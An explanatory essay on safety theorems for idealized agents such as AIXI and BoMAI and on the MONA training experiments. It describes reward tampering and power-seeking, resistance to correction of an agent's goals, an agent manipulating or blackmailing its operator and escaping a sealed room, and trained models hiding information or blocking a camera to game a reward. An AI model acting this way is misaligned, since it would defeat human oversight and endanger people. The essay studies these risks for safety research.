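# Proving AI safety results about idealized agents such as AIXI

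## What is AIXI, and what goes wrong with an ideal reward maximizer?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, within reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from experience which actions bring it a numerical reward. AIXI at first assumes only that some computer program could simulate its surroundings, and it learns the rest. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition is exact, so people can prove theorems about what it would do. A small group of researchers, including Hutter, Tom Everitt and Michael K. Cohen, has used AIXI and related agents to study safety.

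Much of this research starts from the problem that a capable agent that cares only about reward has a reason to take control of whatever produces the reward, instead of doing the task its designers intended. Proposed remedies include agents that operate inside a sealed room and plan only a short way ahead, and cautious agents that defer to a human mentor. Researchers disagree about whether any of this carries over to trained neural networks.

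### The definition

At each time step, the agent takes an action, a, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which together make up a percept, e. The reward is usually a number between 0 and 1. The history, h, is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history. In this setup, the agent's actions cannot affect its own program. *Embedded Agency* (2019) therefore uses AIXI as the model for Alexei, an imagined agent who acts on a world from outside it, and contrasts him with Emmy, who is part of her world and has to worry about threats from within.

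A world-model, ν, is one hypothesis about the environment: it gives probabilities for the next percept from the history and the chosen action. AIXI does not pick one. It keeps every computable world-model in play and predicts with their weighted average, the mixture ξ:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a), summed over all ν

Before any data arrive, the weight of a world-model is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state the definition in this form. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so simple hypotheses begin with an advantage. Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights:

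w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigned to the percepts in the history, given the actions. Suppose one world-model takes 10 bits and another takes 13. The shorter one starts with eight times the weight of the longer one. If the longer one gives each new percept a probability of 0.9 and the shorter one gives it only 0.6, the odds shift toward the longer one by a factor of 1.5 per step, and it has more weight after six steps.

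AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards under ξ, usually with later rewards discounted. Because ξ includes how the weights will shift as evidence comes in, the calculation automatically counts what the agent might gain from learning.

AIXI is incomputable for two reasons. No program can calculate K for every input, and no general procedure can tell in advance which programs will predict well for a while and then run forever without producing the next prediction (the halting problem). Hutter's definition therefore has to include such programs, and their probabilities can add up to less than one. Mathematicians call this kind of distribution a semimeasure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites earlier work by Jan Leike and Hutter on approximations that get arbitrarily close to AIXI in the limit, but there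 is no general way to tell when such a computation has come close enough.

### Why study an agent that nobody can build

People who worry about machines far more capable than today's have no such machine to examine, so they need a definite algorithm to stand in for "future AI" before they can analyse it. Martin and colleagues make roughly this case: a theory of agents' general properties seems indispensable when one has to reason about them "in the absence of a full specification of their implementation".

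Removing the limits on computing power also separates two kinds of fault. Some faults of present systems come from weak learning or poor planning, and one can hope that they fade as the systems improve. Such improvements will not remove a fault that persists even in an agent with perfect inference and perfect planning. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes perfect rationality as "a limit point for increasing intelligence". On that view, designers can use a theorem about the limit to learn where they are heading.

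I think the sorting argument is the stronger of the two, but it justifies few conclusions by itself, because a real system may never come near the limit or may fail in some other way first. Martin and colleagues concede that the computable agents people build may behave differently from the ones in their theorems. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) only hope that safe but intractable designs will inform tractable ones, as AIXI has already informed practical approximations.

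### The box and the camera

Cohen and colleagues give a short version of the tampering argument, in which operators reward AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. In one of AIXI's world-models, reward depends on which key is pressed. That world-model is true, so its weight grows until it dominates. From then on, if some policy would let AIXI overpower the operators and fix its own reward at the maximum, AIXI finds and follows it.

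The operators press the key because they like what the agent did. The argument so far doesn't explain why the agent should settle on the key press, and not their approval, as the source of reward. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne addressed this question in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). Cohen and Hutter summarized their argument in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, and Cohen defended it at length in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

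Cohen and his coauthors assume the designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. Two world-models then fit everything the agent has observed: a "distal" model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and a "proximal" model, in which it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models have made the same predictions, so no amount of past data can show which is right.

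In a hypothetical example, the intended task earns a reward of 0.8 per step under both models. The agent can also tamper, perhaps by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the lens, which earns 1 if the camera model is true and 0 if the box model is true. If the agent gives the camera model probability p, it expects a reward of p from tampering and 0.8 from the task. It therefore tampers if p is above 0.8 and does the task if p is below 0.8.

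When the agent's probability p for the camera model is below 0.8, it has a third choice, which is to test the two models by looking once at a card that differs from the box. Suppose the agent gives up one step's reward to run this test, and that N steps remain. Without the test, it collects 0.8N. With the test, it expects (N − 1)(0.8 + 0.2p), because it will tamper if the camera model is right and go back to work if it is wrong. At p = 0.5, testing is better when more than 9 steps remain. At p = 0.01, it is better when more than 401 remain, which is still a small number for an agent that plans over years. The agent's uncertainty is also, in a sense, illusory, because the designers built the machine so that the camera supplies the reward. If the agent runs the test, it will always see the card, receive the number on it as reward, and discard the box model.

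The danger to people comes from what the agent would do to protect its reward after tampering with it. If it put a card in front of a lens, an engineer would rush to intervene, and an agent that expects to be switched off expects little reward. Cohen's interviewers suggested that the agent could hack its own memory more easily than it could conquer anything. He answered that a hacked agent would still face shutdown the next day, so it would have to secure the machine as well. It would also never reach a point where it had done enough. If more energy could lower the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would use that energy on defences against comets or people. The Conversation's piece concludes that humans would end up competing with it for "every joule of usable energy on Earth".

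The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview.

| What the argument assumes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent guesses at the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows the worth of information | Agents designed to plan otherwise; Cohen has designed one |
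| It has no overwhelming initial bias toward the box model | Chess programs, for which "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than any story about a computer on Earth |
| Testing is cheap | Agents with few available actions, or that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would secure control of the reward | Agents with too few ways to affect the world |
| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent when winning is possible | Cohen finds this one "pretty clear" |

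For AIXI itself, the first two hold by construction. I would expect a theorist to challenge the assumption about bias, which for AIXI concerns program length. If the camera model needs just 30 more bits than the box model, a small amount of code, it starts out about a billion times less likely, and in the invented case the test would be worth running only with some four billion steps to go. Cohen replies that an agent which already models cameras and computers in detail, because its work requires it, needs very little extra code to represent the hypothesis that reward comes from the camera. One of the interviewers proposed putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training. Cohen answered that the designers would then have to tell the agent that those rewards are false, say by pressing a button, and the agent could adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees while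 nobody presses the button", which is slightly longer and just as bad. He conceded that enough measures like this might make the camera model too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to study them.

The assumption that a route to control exists can be disputed in a different way, because it is a claim about the world that mathematics can't settle. One interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen thinks using other advanced agents as guards would not help much, because guards that also maximize reward would accept an offer of maximal reward forever. He says the argument moves uncertainty about the future into the assumptions, which seems fair. The argument also shows designers which assumptions to break. For example, an agent that cares only about its next five rewards never finds the test in the invented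 case worth running. BoMAI, Cohen's design for a short-sighted agent in a sealed room, starts from a related idea.

### Agents that alter their goals or their evidence

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device in the environment that lets an agent change its percepts before they reach it. A reward maximizer has an incentive to use the box because its reward is part of the percept. In response, Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed that an agent should judge outcomes by its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. Hibbard also proved that such an agent would not choose to rewrite its utility function (the rule it uses to score outcomes) to favor delusion, provided it changes itself only for a strict gain.

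Everitt, Filan and colleagues extended this result, and found that everything depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future, and on whether it foresees what a changed self would do. They compared three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to install a function that returns 1 whatever happens.
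- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its current function, but predicts as though its current policy will go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to self-modification and may ruin itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its current function and predicts correctly what its altered self would do. Every optimal policy of this kind makes only harmless changes to itself.

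Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to set its own utility to a constant 1. The hedonistic version does so immediately and then has no reason to play well. The realistic version predicts that its successor would lose at chess, judges that outcome as bad by its current utility function, and so doesn't use the bug.

The researchers list limits to the theorem. A realistic agent also resists its designers when they try to correct a mistaken utility function. If it is supposed to learn its goals over time, it may prefer to stop learning. The proof covers only changes to the agent, so it does not apply to a chess program that tampers with the board display. This is the same problem as the delusion box and the card in front of the camera.

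In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) gave every state of the environment a true reward and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Their first theorem shows that no agent can be guaranteed to do well without some restriction on the corruption. For any environment, there is another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption keeps the observed rewards the same, so the agent can't tell the two apart. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Whatever an agent gains in one environment it loses in the other, so its worst-case shortfall is at least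 half that of the worst possible policy.

A second theorem is more discouraging because it holds even under favorable assumptions: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. In some environments that meet these conditions, a Bayesian agent still loses nearly all the reward it could have earned. This includes an agent that tries to maximize the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence, because nothing in the data distinguishes corrupt states from uncorrupted ones. With ten states open to corruption, the long-run loss is 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

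In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so its only evidence about a corrupt state comes from the state itself. Everitt and colleagues proposed "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, such as stories, a supervisor's choices or an occasional careful human evaluation. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. Then the agent can find the true rewards by majority vote in finite expected time, and its average loss falls to zero. Their other remedy, quantilization, has the agent choose with some randomness instead of always taking the top-scoring option. It may help when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Both remedies concern small, finite worlds, and the majority vote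 works only if someone can guarantee the limit on corruption, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that can corrupt every source at once.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) combines the two strands using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams use squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, circles for everything else, and arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something, meaning that it would do so as a means to reward, only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Removing every such path therefore removes the incentive, however clever the agent is. But a path does not prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another.

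Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to separate two kinds of tampering. An agent may interfere with the reward function itself (the program that computes reward or the human feedback that trains it) or with the information the reward function receives. They place the delusion box in the second category. They recommend preventing the first kind by having the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function, which is close to the realistic agent of 2016. Hibbard's idea of judging outcomes by modelled states is the precedent for preventing the second. Everitt and colleagues report that a combination of design principles removes the incentive for both.

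The "modelled" part is difficult for an agent like AIXI. In the paper's running example, a designer who wants reward to depend on diamonds in the goal area must be able to locate the diamonds inside the agent's world-model. But AIXI's world-models are arbitrary programs, which need not represent the world's state in a way a person would recognize. Cohen and colleagues treat their agent's world-model as a black box for this reason. The diagrams show what a safe agent's incentives would look like, but not how to locate the diamonds in the model.

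### Rewards, death and other goals

Hutter admitted programs that stop predicting into AIXI for technical reasons, but they also affect the agent's behaviour. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They proved that an agent values death exactly as it would value entering a permanent state with reward 0.

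That zero stays fixed when the designer shifts the other rewards. If an agent can get a reward of 0.6 per step by staying alive, it stays alive, because death is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, life gives −0.4 per step, death is still worth 0, and the agent chooses death. In standard reinforcement learning, such a shift doesn't change the ranking of policies. Martin and colleagues proved that AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start, avoids any action that means certain immediate death when rewards are non-negative, and takes such an action whenever one is available when rewards are negative.

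For AIXI, which has to learn, they proved that its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true chance. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it puts more weight on world-models without that risk, and it cannot learn from the death that would correct it. If it has never jumped off a cliff, it may still believe that doing so would kill it.

The team tentatively suggested a use for the result. An agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it became a threat, and this wouldn't require a written rule that the agent could evade. They added that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. For example, its most reliable way to die might also kill others.

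Wyeth and Hutter also consider this missing probability, but their aim is to extend AIXI beyond reward. They cite the argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne as a reason to do so, and define a version of AIXI that maximizes a utility function over whole histories, with or without a reward signal. The function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future cannot matter too much. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if the agent can press a button only once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, waiting one more step is always better. They also give the missing probability a second interpretation, as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then values each policy by its worst case over all the ways of assigning the missing probability. When rewards are non-negative and can be zero, this gives the same values as the standard definition.

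So AIXI no longer has to maximize a reward signal, and a designer can in principle give it any continuous goal, but choosing that goal is a separate problem. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) grant that most reward hacking in the earlier literature did little harm. But they argue that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough, because human preferences are too complex to write down.

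## How can an agent be proved to want no power outside its room?

If a goal about the far future is hard to specify safely, a designer can leave the far future out of the goal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) does this with BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Like AIXI, BoMAI learns by Bayesian inference, maximizes reward and is far beyond what any computer could run. But it maximizes only the reward it gets during one session in a sealed room, and the session ends before its actions can affect anything outside. Its designers call an agent unambitious if it has no incentive to gain power over the outside world.

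### The room

BoMAI's computer is in the room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a short text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to leave early, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The operator is there to judge work that requires a person, such as a research proposal, rather than as a safety measure. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks.

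Suppose an episode has ten steps and the task gives a reward of 0.7 per step, or 7 in all. BoMAI also has a plan to send the operator out with a message that would win it control of the company that owns the computer. The plan needs the door open at step 4. Even with the maximum reward of 1 per step until then, BoMAI would get at most 4, because the other six steps give no reward, so it does the task. If the door opened at step 8 instead, BoMAI could get as much as 8, but all of it would come from inside the room, and nothing the message achieved outside would add to it.

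This reasoning fails if the room leaks. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells. There is a near-vacuum inside each shell, and a metal cage around the outer one blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. The designers also considered whether an operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and found that a human body stops about one every few years.

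Cohen presented a draft for criticism in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). One commenter would not trust any such box to contain a superintelligence, because it might understand physics better than the box's builders. Cohen thought it very unlikely that a person and a computer with limited energy could exploit a channel that physicists don't know about.

### How BoMAI chooses its actions

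At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks its single most probable world-model, whereas AIXI averages over all of its models. BoMAI then follows the policy that the chosen model predicts will earn the most reward before the episode ends. A safety proof therefore has to show only that the chosen model is harmless.

BoMAI also has to explore, and it leaves that to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. In some episodes the mentor chooses every action. The probability of such an episode is

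p = min(1, η · IG)

Here IG is the expected information gain, or how much BoMAI expects a mentor episode to shift its beliefs about the world and the mentor's policy. The constant η sets how readily BoMAI asks for help. If η is 0.5 and the expected gain is 0.4, the mentor takes over with probability 0.2. Cohen explained in the forum discussion that BoMAI doesn't choose its own experiments because a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether that was a cheat code.

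### Rewards stored in silicon

The room makes outside power useless in fact, but BoMAI acts on what its world-model predicts, and one false model can fit any amount of data. In the true model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in the false one it is whatever the computer's memory later holds for that step. The two models predict the same rewards as long as nobody alters the memory.

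In the ten-step example, the memory model makes power outside the room useful again. BoMAI might persuade the operator to start a process after leaving the room, and that process would change all ten stored rewards to 1. This plan is worth 10, while the task is worth only 7. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal influence diagram does not guarantee a safe agent, because the agent's own model may not match the diagram.

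The repair changes which programs can serve as world-models. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, and it runs in two phases. During an episode, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards, with only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't write output.

A room has a limited number of possible states, so a limited memory is enough to predict what happens inside it. The true model can therefore hold the outside world fixed during the episode and update it afterwards. But the memory model must compute what people outside will do to the computer before it outputs the reward, and that computation must fit into the ℓ cells.

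The prior then penalizes memory:

w(ν) ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

With β = 0.5, each extra cell halves the prior, so twenty extra cells cut it by a factor of about a million. Evidence can normally overcome a low prior, but the memory model makes exactly the same predictions as the true model, so evidence never raises its weight relative to the true model's. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues also count the machine's internal states, since a program could otherwise store uncounted information there. Doubling the number of states lowers the prior as much as adding one memory cell.

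### The theorems and what they need

The results about BoMAI's ability depend on an assumption called Prior Support, under which the hypotheses BoMAI considers include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Its prior must also have finite entropy, which means BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn.

In each episode, BoMAI's expected information gain is at least p · IG, where p is the probability that it explores. Since p is at most η · IG, that gain is at least p²/η. The total expected gain is finite, so the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite too, and p must shrink toward zero.

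The mentor's work may still never end. If p were 1/i in episode i, the sum of its squares would be finite, but the expected number of mentor episodes would grow without limit. The growth would be slow, reaching only about 14 mentor episodes in the first million. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough, which gives up the guarantee of further improvement.

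"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" also proves that BoMAI's predictions become accurate in the limit, both for the mentor's policy and for its own. BoMAI's expected reward per episode is therefore at least the mentor's in the limit. The paper conjectures that BoMAI will do vastly better than a human.

A world-model is "benign" if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The safety theorem is that, as β goes to 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The theorem requires a second assumption, called Space Requirements, which is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during episodes than the true model does.

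Given that assumption, the proof is short. With a small enough β, BoMAI very probably ends up choosing only models that use no more memory than the true one. The models it chooses also become accurate. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory must be benign. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

This result is asymptotic and does not establish when BoMAI becomes safe. A smaller β also means that BoMAI will need more data before it prefers the true model to a cruder one, because the true model needs memory too. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period should be safe as well, because BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

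Prior Support is a mild assumption about the world, similar to AIXI's. But it makes BoMAI completely impractical, because BoMAI has to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives.

The safety proof depends mainly on the Space Requirements assumption, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten environments on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. For each one, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median and compared the width of its largest hidden layer with the number of variables that describe the environment. Width generally rose with the number of variables, from 20 units for a problem with two variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But the width was only 400 for another problem with 24 variables, and 8 for one with three.

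Many of these networks learned which actions to take and did not predict their environment, and their builders may have chosen the widths out of habit. The comparison also leaves out the case that matters, in which one environment contains the other. Cohen and colleagues say this case should be tested next and write that "we certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

### The 2019 debate

Cohen offered prize money for good criticism of the draft, and most of the $365 went to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the computer engineer Wei Dai.

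Christiano argued that the result would hold in the limit without any special treatment of memory. BoMAI's favored model loses weight whenever it predicts worse than the true model. That can happen only finitely many times, so after some last error BoMAI behaves as it should. Cohen replied that the memory model makes no errors unless someone tampers with the memory, so BoMAI would have to try something dangerous before the data could lower that model's weight. He wanted a proof that didn't rely on BoMAI first behaving dangerously.

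Christiano seems to be right about the limit, and his point applies to the later versions too. A guarantee that allows any finite number of disasters is of little use if the first one is fatal. The memory penalty is meant to prevent that first disaster, but the theorem does not prove that it will. Cohen suggested letting the mentor run the early episodes, and acknowledged that BoMAI might still have an inaccurate model for a while after taking over from the mentor.

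Christiano also objected that BoMAI would give answers that look good to a human but may not be good. People who relied on it could fall behind others with less restricted AI advisors. Cohen accepted that description of BoMAI but replied that people can survive an unambitious agent's mistakes, and so can learn from them. For example, a cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it, find that it fails, and return better able to judge the next one.

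In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues added two variants to address this. One puts two competing agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other scores the agent by how well the operator predicts real events after talking to it, with no reward for pleasing anyone. When the agent forecasts the record of those events, it treats the record as something its own actions can't change.

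Dai was more worried about BoMAI's influence on the operator. In his example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI will say no, because a yes would make the operator leave the room and end the rewards. More generally, BoMAI has an incentive to manipulate the operator into giving full marks, and a manipulated operator might spread a harmful and very persuasive idea outside the room. Dai therefore objected to the draft's description of the agent as "benign", and Cohen changed the title to "unambitious".

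Cohen replied that BoMAI would have no reason to make the idea harmful outside, and that an accidental catastrophe would be surprising. Designers could also add a second person who watches the operator and ends the episode at any sign of manipulation. Dai answered that repeated repairs of this kind give the agent more chances to find a catastrophic form of manipulation. Neither persuaded the other, and the theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because it concerns incentives and this harm would be a side effect.

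Cohen and colleagues discuss a related danger, that BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside the room unless it is rewarded. They think the threat would be weak because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving. This defence assumes that the operator recognizes what is happening.

Dai's other objection won the largest prize, $120. A short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants might work out that someone is using their universe to make predictions. They could then predict our world accurately for long enough that the program becomes BoMAI's favored model, and afterwards use their predictions to make BoMAI manipulate the operator. Such a program could be shorter than a direct description of a good prediction method, because the inhabitants would invent the method themselves.

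Cohen replied that a program that just predicts well should be simpler and faster than one that simulates minds which predict well and later turn on their users. He added that BoMAI uses only its top model, which would prevent many simulated civilizations, each with a little weight, from combining their influence. Christiano doubted that this helped, and pointed out that the theorem allows simulated minds to cause trouble any finite number of times.

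Some of this debate concerned a prior that Cohen has since abandoned. The draft's prior penalized world-models for the time they took to run but not for the time needed to write them down. Christiano pointed out that a program could avoid the penalty by computing its predictions in advance and storing them in a huge lookup table. He estimated that the penalty would have no effect until after an unimaginably large number of episodes, and Cohen conceded the point. Dai's arguments about how slowly an ordinary computer simulates quantum physics also depended on that penalty.

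Cohen revised the prior in May 2019, and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2020 replaced it with the memory penalty. This removed the original lookup-table objection and two of the draft's assumptions. The points about the limit, convincing answers and manipulation remain, because they don't depend on the prior. Simulated minds may also remain a problem, because the new prior doesn't penalize running time, or memory used between episodes. A simulated civilization could do its thinking between episodes and leave a compact predictor for the episode itself. If it meant to mislead BoMAI later, its model would eventually fail the accuracy test, but perhaps only after misleading BoMAI.

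### Myopia in trained models

Nobody can run BoMAI, but its short horizon is easier to apply to ordinary machine learning than its room is. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea at Google DeepMind with a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to take actions that lead to high reward later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

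A theorem based on causal influence diagrams shows that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state and rewards but not any later ones. BoMAI can manipulate its operator gradually, over a whole episode of messages. MONA removes the incentive for this gradual manipulation, though the agent still has a reason to make a single action look better than it is.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, and gave both methods the same feedback:

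- *Writing tests and code.* Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. With MONA it earned less of the reward used in training, but its code did better on hidden, high-quality tests.
- *Loan decisions.* The same model summarized an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored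 about as well as it could without that information.
- *Blocking a camera.* In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. MONA agents pushed in one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact figures for the camera task from the original team's released data on neural-network agents. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera to score twice in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, it blocked the camera in 0.0% of runs and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

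These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden signals returned. The summary writer had learned to influence the frozen copy. So the overseer has to judge whether a step seems sensible without looking at how it turned out.

That restriction reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have had trouble learning it. If approval reflects how well an expert could continue from each position, a MONA agent that optimizes perfectly does at least as well as the expert. This resembles BoMAI's guarantee relative to its mentor, but ordinary training can produce a stronger agent. In January 2025 Farquhar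 and colleagues thought MONA "probably unnecessary" for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as code that hard-codes the answers a test expects. The researchers could not prove that a shorter horizon always means less cheating. A short-sighted agent can take the first half of a scheme because that half happens to earn reward, and then find the rest within its horizon.

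In the camera experiments above, the approval came from a perfect overseer. Heath replaced that overseer with classifiers trained to estimate whether an action was intended behavior or cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to discover the cheat, so its not cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

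## How does pessimism stop an agent from doing what has never been done?

BoMAI can work only inside a sealed room, one session at a time. For an agent that acts outside such a room for years, some mistakes would be permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always return to an earlier state. Without that assumption, exploration (trying actions whose results the agent can't yet predict) becomes dangerous.

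### Exploring too little or too much

AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total discounted reward, so it may stop early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks this step is as likely to come as not. With a discount of 10% per step, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for sticking to the first. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up, even if the action would give a reward from step 101 on.

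An unlucky prior makes this much worse. AIXI's prior depends on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed languages that give AIXI a "dogmatic" prior, under which it expects to go to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, if it ever departs from some chosen policy. While AIXI follows the policy, the hell model makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so AIXI never sees evidence against it. AIXI can then keep following a policy even if it expects to earn just over 0.01 out of a possible 1. When predicting bits, it could get only a third of them right forever, which is worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural, but they knew of no successful definition of a natural one.

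A designer might instead require asymptotic optimality, which means that in every computable environment, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it finds itself. AIXI lacks this property, but a few other agents have it, and Cohen and colleagues proved that it leads to their destruction or incapacitation.

Suppose an agent has tried something 50 times and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches the real one so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st try. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again. The same argument then applies after the 51st try. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries. With probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. The proof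 assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out on flying for the rest of his life.

They propose leaving exploration to a mentor, as BoMAI does. Unless the mentor can recognize danger as it arises, they prefer one who acts to one who only vetoes, because a person might never take a long, strange and catastrophic series of actions, yet fail to recognize it when a machine begins it. Their agent, Mentee, gets at least as much reward as its mentor in the limit. But when Mentee acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward as AIXI does, so it may still carry out a drastic new plan that it expects to be highly rewarded.

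### Planning for the worst case

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) plans for the worst case among the world-models it takes seriously. It needs this kind of caution because a complicated world hardly ever repeats a situation exactly. In a simple world, it could instead limit itself to actions it had seen the mentor take in the same situation.

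Their pessimistic agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until they cover more than a share β of the total. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these models gives it, and it follows the policy with the highest score. Here is an invented example with three world-models:

| World-model | Posterior | Value of a novel act | Value of a familiar act |
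|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

AIXI would expect 0.87 from the novel act and take it. At β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B, whose weights sum to 0.9. The novel act is worth at least 0.9 in both, so the agent takes it too. At β = 0.95, it must also consider C, where the novel act is worth 0, and it chooses the familiar act.

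A pessimistic agent with a moderate β can take risks that AIXI would avoid. If the novel act were worth 0.75 in A and B, AIXI would expect 0.675 from it and choose the familiar act. The agent with β = 0.8 would ignore C and try the novel act.

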